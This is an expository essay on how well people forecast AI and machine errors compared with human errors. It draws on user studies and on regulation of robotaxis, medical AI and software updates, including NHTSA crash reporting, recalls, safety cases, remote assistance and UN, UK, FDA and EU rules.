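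| | Forecasts about a person | Forecasts about ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast of success | 64% | 80% |
| On the easiest problems | About 85% | About 90% |
| On the hardest problems | About 30% | About 65% |
| Change in forecast per 10 points of difficulty | −6.7 points | −3.2 points |
| Actual change per 10 points of difficulty | −10 points | About −1 point, not significant |

Participants therefore expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones. How much a single result changed their forecasts also depended on how hard the problem was for humans. For every 10 points of difficulty, their forecasts rose by 1.6 points more after they saw ChatGPT solve the problem, and fell by about 0.8 points less after they saw it fail.

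Participants' forecasts fell half as steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT as for people. They may have only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or they may have thought that computers are better at maths. The second explanation fits the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, whose forecasts for people fell by 3.5 points per 10 points of difficulty, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

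Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey picks from answers people have already checked, so it usually fails by answering the wrong question. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful exchanges and then two useless ones. Half the parents saw useless answers that a person might give by mistake, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. The other half saw equally useless but stranger answers, such as one about baby food.

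The stranger errors reduced parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the other errors did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw the stranger errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% in the other group. Within three weeks, 1.3% had used the chatbot (about six people), compared with 3.3% (about fifteen), so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on trust. Dewey was usually helpful, and the researchers judged the stranger errors to be no worse a sign of its quality. Stranger errors are easier to notice, though, because a parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food knows at once to look elsewhere.

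### Forecasting other people

The same maths experiment supports the claim that people can forecast human failures, with some error. Participants underestimated how well strangers would do on the easiest problems and overestimated how well they would do on the hardest. Even so, their forecasts predicted people's results much better than they predicted ChatGPT's.

Participants had to try each problem before making a forecast. If a participant struggled with a problem, that was evidence that other people would struggle too, but almost no evidence about whether ChatGPT would. This is a small-scale example of the shared mind described in step 3.

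Vafa and colleagues got a similar result in a side experiment on high-school chemistry and logic puzzles. Participants knew the answers came from either people or AI systems, but not which. Their forecasts were better calibrated for people. When participants were more confident that a person would get the next question right, the person usually did better, but this was much less clear for language models. Hiding the source makes the comparison fairer, because participants couldn't apply different expectations to people and machines. But only 15 people supplied the human answers, and Vafa and colleagues don't claim the result holds for other subjects.

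Both experiments used ordinary people and school-type questions. Licensing requires a harder prediction about how a trained person will do in conditions she hasn't met. No study cited here measures how well people predict an expert's mistakes outside her own field. A patient who has seen a heart surgeon do brilliant work might well overrate the surgeon's advice on nutrition, much as the imaginary user overrated the model that could do hard calculus.

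### Newer models

How hard people find a task may predict some newer models' errors better than it predicted ChatGPT's in 2023. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and language models tended to fail on the same kinds of everyday reasoning questions. For one model, gemma-4-12b, accuracy across categories had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the results of scientific experiments. The models did better on experiments that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict, and the experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did.

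*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that the more reasoning a model did, the less its difficulty with a problem matched that of human examinees. If that holds generally, people who predict a model's errors from what humans find hard will be least accurate with the systems they are most likely to trust with hard problems. For image recognition, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites studies in which people could often predict which images a system would misclassify, but it also cites errors that people found baffling.

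Projection is a reasonable first guess for someone who knows nothing else about a system, as Dreyfuss and Raux accept. But the user can't tell from the task alone whether the guess is good.

### Learning with practice

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether experience corrects the guess. Participants assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to assign easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI.

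When the AI had a name, a human-like logo and a typing effect, 55% of participants settled on this policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. Most people therefore learned the pattern in one sitting, and more did when nothing encouraged them to think of the machine as a person. Choosing the AI for everything was only slightly worse than the best policy. In the final round of 20 problems, participants would solve 13.2 on average by using the AI throughout and 14.4 by following the best policy. In an earlier, larger sample, participants also chose the AI for everything less often in the black-box version, but they didn't choose the best policy more often, apparently because they misjudged which problems people found hard.

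Teaching can also help people predict a model's errors. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues asked 20 people when they would rely on GPT-3.5, taught them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). But everyone saw the same 20 questions both times, the study had no untaught group, and the participants were doctoral students and their friends.

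The lessons also made participants worse at predicting failures in some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. They seem to have applied descriptions of the machine's weaknesses to questions that the descriptions didn't fit.

Better models' errors may also show less of a pattern for users to learn. In a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for types that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, and only one for GPT-4o, which accounted for 11.2%. A lower threshold would reveal more types, but users would then have to distrust the model on many problems it usually gets right.

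Practice doesn't help everyone equally. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people with fluent or intermediate knowledge of the source language got steadily better at judging a translation system's errors, while those with basic knowledge struggled. Seeing a transcript of the speech helped, but highlighting suspected errors encouraged people to rely on the system too much. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) describes users of an AI coding assistant who needed more than five repeated failures to realise that they had misunderstood what it could do, which is more than a supervising driver can safely allow.

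Some apparent learning is the ability to spot a wrong answer once it appears. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), 80 novices in cancer diagnosis departed from an AI's classification far more when it was wrong than when it was right (0.756 against 0.138 on the study's measure). That ability is useful in a clinic, where the novice can see the case. But the result doesn't show that novices could predict which cases the AI would get wrong, which someone deciding where to deploy it needs to know.

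Even after practice, participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) continued to expect an AI agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, despite evidence to the contrary. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that people who saw an AI make confident mistakes became worse at judging when it was right. Their judgment recovered after about 25 more examples, but they still trusted the AI less and bet less on its answers.

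### After an update

A user's knowledge of a machine's errors can become outdated when the machine is updated. Suppose an assistant gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, all involving dates. An experienced user looks up dates herself and makes no errors. An update then fixes the dates but introduces five errors elsewhere. The assistant's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but hers falls from 100% to 95% because she still checks only dates.

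*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats this as a design problem. It models the user's knowledge as a function that marks each input according to whether she trusts the system on it, and recommends updates that stay compatible with that knowledge. In the example, the developer would have to avoid new errors on questions the old version got right, even if that meant a smaller overall gain.

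Users don't reliably notice when an update means they need to relearn a system's errors. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept their trust in a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that merely telling users about an update can help to repair trust after failures. But users can regain trust without knowing where the new version fails, and no study cited here measures how much of a learned error pattern still holds after an update.

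Waymo says its school bus violations began with a software release in August 2025. Anyone who had watched the cars wait for buses that spring could no longer rely on what they had seen, even though the cars looked the same.

### How long a machine stays unfamiliar

These experiments best fit the view that people mispredict machines' errors because they are unfamiliar with how machines fail, and that this unfamiliarity fades with exposure, though slowly and unevenly. The experiments by Vafa and colleagues and by Dreyfuss and Raux took each participant only about 5 to 15 minutes, and many of the models in these studies are now out of date, so the results can't show what years of daily use would do. But they make it unlikely that people simply can't learn how a machine fails.

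If unfamiliarity fades, step 4 is strongest for new machines and new users, and weakens as people gain experience. It would count heavily against a robotaxi in its first month in a city, but much less against the same software five years later.

But software rarely stays the same for five years. If each major update makes a machine unfamiliar again, much of the argument still holds. The machine would be hard to predict because its developer changes the software often, and not only because its mind is unlike ours, which is the reason the argument's defenders usually give. A developer could then make its machine more predictable by changing it less, but would have to leave known faults in place for longer.

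The people most affected are those who have to decide on the spot whether to rely on a machine, such as a driver supervising Tesla's software or a patient reading a chatbot's advice. A licensing authority has more time and can test each new version before release instead of guessing from experience with the last one.

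## Institutions built for human error and what exists for machine error

A licensing authority doesn't have to foresee every driver's mistakes, because other safeguards deal with many of them later. Police stop people who drive badly, and haulage firms limit how long their drivers work. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that such safeguards work because they fit the way people go wrong. Casinos rotate their dealers because long spells at one task lead to mistakes. Hospital staff mark the correct limb before an operation and count the instruments.

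According to Schneier and Sanders, people tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge and in clusters, so someone who makes one calculus error will probably make more. People make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they often admit when they are out of their depth. AI systems, and language models in particular, make mistakes at seemingly random times, across all subjects and with full confidence. Schneier and Sanders conclude that safeguards built for human error will help only partly and that we need new ones.

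The earlier evidence only partly supports Schneier and Sanders's thesis. As they describe, ChatGPT's failures on maths problems in 2023 had little to do with how hard people found the problems. But image networks repeat each other's errors more than people do, so those errors aren't random, and a Waymo car in Austin stopped and requested help when it was unsure about a school bus. Schneier and Sanders accept that some odd machine behaviour is more human than it looks. For instance, a small change of wording can alter a language model's answer, just as pollsters find it can alter a person's. Their thesis is more convincing if it means that machine errors have patterns our safeguards weren't designed for.

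Their examples also work in different ways. Rotating dealers helps only if tiredness causes the errors, whereas counting instruments works whatever the cause, and would catch a clamp left behind by a surgical robot. Safeguards that check the result should therefore work fairly well for machines, but those that control working conditions need a new explanation of what causes the errors.

### Tiredness and working hours

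American truck drivers carrying goods may drive for at most 11 hours before they must take 10 hours off. The limit makes sense because tiredness builds up with time awake in nearly everyone, and sleep removes it. An employer can control the risk by tracking hours, without testing the driver.

Software doesn't tire, but its performance changes when somebody updates it or when conditions change, such as when a clinic replaces a scanner. The equivalent of a rest break is therefore a new test after each important change. Medicine has part of such a system, but US federal law doesn't require a robotaxi company to show a regulator any test results before it releases new software.

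Limits on working hours still matter for people who supervise machines, but they would not have been enough to prevent the crash in Tempe, where the operator had a monotonous task and was distracted by a phone.

### Inexperience and supervised practice

Graduated licences rely on the fact that new drivers are most dangerous in their first months of driving alone and improve with practice. Robotaxi companies do something similar when they begin with a safety driver and a small area.

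Federal regulators have now formally adopted this approach for vehicles that need an exemption from vehicle standards, for example because they have no pedals. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency used to set one fixed list of conditions for a vehicle's whole life. It can now issue operating permissions and change them as the software develops or safety problems appear. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received the first commercial exemption of this kind in July 2026. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) puts the limit at 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

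A teenager gains experience from six months of driving, but software stays the same until its developer changes it, and a change can remove an ability it had. Waymo's school bus violations began with an update to cars that already had a long record. A machine's probation should therefore restart, at least in part, with each major release. NHTSA could use its adjustable permissions for this, but they cover only vehicles that need an exemption.

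A company can also release software in stages. Suppose a new version wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 100 and each car meets one such bus a day (both figures are invented). If the company installs it in 3,000 cars at once, it should expect 30 violations on the first day. If it starts with 60 cars for five days, they meet 300 buses. The company should then expect only three violations, and it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing at least one.

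### Missed findings and second readers

A second radiologist is useful because two readers' mistakes overlap only partly. Two networks tend to share more of their errors, so a machine needs a checker that works differently. Radiologists already provide this check where they work with software in breast screening, and the results from Sweden are good.

Schneier and Sanders suggest a check that people would find too annoying: ask a language model the same question several times in different words and combine the answers. Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time. If each error is independent of the others, a majority of three answers is wrong with probability

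3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Taking the majority answer from repeated runs removes errors that vary between runs, but not errors caused by a shortcut the model uses every time. If the model always fails on the same tenth of the questions, the majority answer is still wrong 10% of the time.

They also propose training models to make more human-like mistakes. Users might then find the errors easier to anticipate, but a radiologist and her software would be more likely to miss the same cancer.

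### Bad driving, fines and bans

Fines work on drivers who dislike paying and can change their behaviour, while disqualification works even on drivers who won't change, because it takes them off the road.

A car has no money to pay a fine, but its owner does. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026) reports that state representative Chad Clifford wants a clear way to ticket a car with nobody behind the wheel. One Waymo in Denver had driven through a pedestrian-only farmers' market while vendors were setting up. Texas already had a way to ticket driverless cars, since Waymo's school bus recall listed traffic citations from there.

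A fine that would deter a human driver is trivial for a company with thousands of cars, so fines need to be much larger to have the same effect. Bans carry over to machines better than fines do. When California suspended Cruise and later barred Waymo from freeways, each order applied to every copy of the software at once. This is reasonable because the cars probably share the fault, whereas banning a thousand human drivers after one drove badly would be unfair. Texas has also moved towards treating the fleet as the licence holder. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new regulations on licensing and emergency response plans, adopted after robotaxis blocked first responders.

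### Finding out about failures

Before 2021, NHTSA learned about crashes involving automation from news reports, the police or companies that volunteered the information. Its Standing General Order now requires companies to report them. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025, and 787 involving driver assistance. Its contact with companies contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026.

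The agency narrowed the order in June 2025. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members run driver licensing in the United States and Canada, described the effects in comments to the government (AAMVA, 2026). Companies used to report every crash of an automated driving system, with monthly reports for minor ones. They now must report a minor crash only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage and the automated car was either the only vehicle involved or the one that struck the other. The association welcomed another change, which requires a report within five days if a vehicle has to be towed, even when the automated car is empty.

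NHTSA says the crashes it no longer requires companies to report seldom led to follow-up. AAMVA replies that a car hit by someone else may have failed to detect the danger and avoid it, and that minor failures can form a pattern. Both points have some merit. Other vehicles hit Uber's test cars many times before the Tempe crash, and those incidents gave no obvious warning about pedestrians, but nobody can look for patterns in crashes that companies don't report.

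AAMVA also wants each report to record whether the car was inside its operational design domain. That would help separate failures in new conditions from failures in the conditions the car was designed for.

A larger gap is that the order covers crashes, and many failures in Waymo's record weren't crashes. School districts and police found out about cars passing buses or entering closed lanes because somebody was watching. The European Commission has proposed tracking warning signs, such as near misses, as part of the UN's work on automated driving. A summary of its paper by GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of vehicle regulations, describes a test on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883. That distance is a useful signal for rear-end crashes, but it could miss a car entering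 a closed lane with plenty of space ahead.

### Recalls and whether they work

A recall requires a manufacturer to fix a safety defect for free. The procedure suits faulty parts. A sound replacement brake hose fixes every car that gets it, so regulators can sensibly track how many owners have had the work done. A software update can reach every car within days, but it is difficult to establish whether the new version behaves correctly.

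NHTSA can investigate a recall remedy, as it did with Waymo's school bus correction, but it opened that investigation almost a year after the recall. The agency still seems to focus mostly on the speed and completion of recalls. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) says the agency's November workshop on recalls would discuss ways to speed them up, explain risks better and raise completion rates.

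A better check would count successes as well as failures. By the same arithmetic as for staged releases, 300 correct stops in a row after a fix would make a failure rate of 1% or more unlikely, and about 3,000 would make a rate of 0.1% or more unlikely. A large fleet could collect that evidence quickly during term time. The crash order doesn't require companies to report such counts, so outsiders have to judge a fix by the failures that become known.

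### Safety cases and unknown hazards

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer breaks the overall claim into smaller ones, such as "the car stays out of closed lanes", and gives evidence for each. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, explains what a safety case should cover. Koopman was its lead author. The standard lists many hazards to consider and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving. Developers also choose measurements that will show if a claim proves wrong once the system is in use. If Waymo's case included the claim about closed lanes, the first incidents in Phoenix would have disproved it, and the whole argument for freeway driving would have needed review.

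ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, deals with functional insufficiencies. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then try to make the known hazards safe and find unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. In Tempe, the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. This was an insufficiency in the specification, and a person crossing there triggered it.

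Developers can estimate how often new hazards will turn up, even though no one can list them in advance. The statistician I. J. Good published a rule, which he credited to Alan Turing, for a similar problem with rare species. If n₁ kinds of event have occurred exactly once in N events, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about n₁/N. A developer who has logged 10,000 unusual events, with 200 kinds seen only once, should expect about 2% of future unusual events to be of a new kind. This partly answers the complaint that a machine's record gives no information about surprises. But the estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so figures from city streets wouldn't hold on a freeway.

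A safety case is the closest thing a machine has to Koopman's birth certificate, because it gives reasons to expect good behaviour beyond the test, but it is much easier to get wrong. A British inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers it should have identified. A developer arguing for its own product may make the same mistake, so it matters a great deal that the assessor is independent.

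### Help from a distance

Waymo describes remote assistance as advice for a car in an ambiguous situation. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. They answer within seconds on average and don't steer, and the car's software can reject their advice.

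*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares seven autonomous vehicle companies, none of which would disclose how often its remote staff intervene. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Among the companies that gave figures, average one-way communication delays range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit.

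Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on how much help its cars get. With about 3,000 cars and 70 assistants, the average car could get at most about 80 seconds of an assistant's time per hour, or more if part of the fleet is parked. This limit doesn't measure how much the cars depend on people, since one short answer from an assistant can decide whether a car passes a school bus.

The delays matter less than the report suggests when a car has already stopped, for example behind a bus, though a car at 45 mph travels 16 feet in a quarter of a second. The overseas licences also don't explain the mistake in Austin, because that assistant was in Michigan. A standard for remote assistance should therefore include a test of the job itself, with video from real cars and questions that are easy to answer wrongly.

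In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Senator Edward J. Markey accepts that remote staff may be an important backup (Markey, 2026). His office says he also plans a bill on their location, qualifications and response delays (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### Tests or audits

Regulators disagree about what should replace the driving test. In March 2026, NHTSA began work on the first national performance standards for automated driving. American law requires such standards to be objective, with tests that let a manufacturer make sure its vehicle complies. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, told Stillman that a manufacturer should "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes (*US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*). He wants to identify "behavioral competencies", write tests for them and finish before President Trump's term ends. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes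 Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million consortium that will gather data for the standards.

Telling manufacturers exactly what a test will contain is fair to them, but a developer who knows every scenario can tune the software to pass, which brings back the problem with shortcuts. NHTSA could reduce this problem by publishing the range of scenarios and drawing the actual ones at random.

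The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026, with American support. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs, the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on pass/fail criteria. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) adds that manufacturers need audited safety management and must record safety data. An audit can find hazards that no test includes, but it depends on the auditor's skill and on what the company reveals.

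The UN rules aren't in force yet. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but they come under two treaties with different procedures. Under one, member countries accept each other's approvals. The formal notice of UN Regulation No. 185 under that treaty is dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation will be adopted and take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the other treaty, which has no mutual recognition (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Under that treaty, the rules take effect only through each country's own regulations (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

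The UN regulation and the British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 both use human drivers as the standard for machines. The UN standard is "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The British Act requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Under the Act, authorities can fine a company, order it to change its cars or withdraw the cars' authorisation. The Act is law, but its full system isn't running yet, and the government has aimed to have it running in the second half of 2027.

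This is a higher standard than the crash comparisons used for Waymo, which include drunk and distracted drivers. It is also hard to apply. Judging Waymo's car in Santa Monica requires knowing whether a careful driver would have slowed down before the child appeared. The British government has proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) lists two approaches, one using a model of a reference driver and the other using rules of behaviour. Two manufacturers could then judge the same car against different ideas of a careful driver. The standard also assumes the claim in step 3, that a competent driver would cope with conditions nobody has studied.

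Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the US regulator withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, in June. The agency is preparing new voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, and is taking comments until July 2027. After NHTSA's July letter about emergency scenes, a member of Congress introduced a bill that would go further. Fischer says it would require a hotline that answers within 30 seconds and require cars to comply within two minutes when ordered to avoid an area. These requirements would help at a known fire, but not at a crash that emergency services haven't reported yet.

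### Medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the clearest counterpart to a new test after each change. A 2022 law lets developers submit a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. The plan describes the changes the developer expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application.

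If a scanner update shifts a mammography model's scores, the model's plan could allow a new cut-off at each clinic, specify which local images the developer must use to set it, and require a minimum sensitivity before the change goes live. This is a good arrangement for changes somebody foresaw, but it won't help if the clinic doesn't notice the shift.

Monitoring after approval is weaker. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, which works well when a device such as a pump breaks. But radiologists miss cancers too, so a missed cancer rarely looks like a software fault, even if the model's accuracy has been falling for months. The reporting rules don't require anyone to measure that accuracy at each hospital. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including changes over time.

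The European Union's AI Act deals with changing conditions more directly. A high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life and be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings. Developers must also consider the place and setting of use when they choose training data, which matters for models that move to new hospitals. Lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026). Cars are largely exempt because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle rules.

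### Logs, replay and one correction for every copy

Defenders of machines can reply that software allows safeguards that no one could apply to people. Investigators in Tempe could trace what Uber's software did from moment to moment, whereas a human driver might not remember what she saw. Engineers can also test a new version on the same recorded scene and send the correction to every car, while a driver who learns from a crash improves only her own driving.

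This is the best reply to Schneier and Sanders, and parts of it have already proved useful. Uber used the logs to identify exactly which rules to change. A hospital can test a model on its own patients without acting on the output, which would be an unusual way to test a new doctor.

Each of these safeguards still depends on people using it well. Tesla had data from its fleet but told NHTSA that it couldn't identify all its crashes in poor visibility. Cruise had a recording of the dragging, and regulators said the company hadn't told them about it. Waymo could correct thousands of cars within days, yet some kept passing school buses and entering closed lanes. A bad update also reaches every car as easily as a good one.

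Replay also has a technical limit: once the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, and engineers have to simulate how other road users would have reacted. A fix can pass every replayed incident and fail on a similar one. Waymo's second fix for construction zones failed within months, though nobody outside the company knows how it was tested.

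Newer designs may make this harder. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a paper for the UN working group in which Japan raises concerns about end-to-end systems, where a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Engineers may struggle to reproduce such a system's behaviour or to find the root cause of an accident. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. If a single network had learned to do that, a reviewer would have had no written rule to find. The remaining option is to test the network many times under varied conditions. This is easier with software than with a person, but someone still has to choose the conditions.

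### In force, proposed and missing

This was the position in early December 2026:

| Safeguard for machines | Status |
|---|---|
| Crash reports to NHTSA | In force by order; NHTSA is drafting a permanent rule |
| Software recalls | In force |
| Checks that a recall worked | In force, but only when NHTSA decides to investigate |
| Exemptions with adjustable conditions | In force, with Zoox as the first commercial case |
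| Safety cases | Voluntary under UL 4600; part of the UN rules due in January 2027 |
| American performance standards | At an early stage, with no proposed text |
| American rules on remote assistance | No federal standard; Markey plans a bill |
| British authorisation of self-driving cars | Law passed in 2024, full system not yet running |
| FDA change control plans | In force and optional |
| EU robustness duties | Law passed, main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
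| Federal reports of dangerous driving without a crash | Missing |
| Federal approval of each new robotaxi software version | Missing |

The last gap may be the less serious one, because requiring approval of every version would delay good corrections along with bad ones, and a staged release with public results could catch many of the same faults.

Reports of dangerous driving without a crash would be more useful, especially if companies also had to report how many school buses, closed lanes and emergency scenes their cars had encountered. NHTSA could start with a few situations it already knows cause trouble. It could then calculate a failure rate for each one and compare the rates before and after a recall, without waiting for a school district to send videos.
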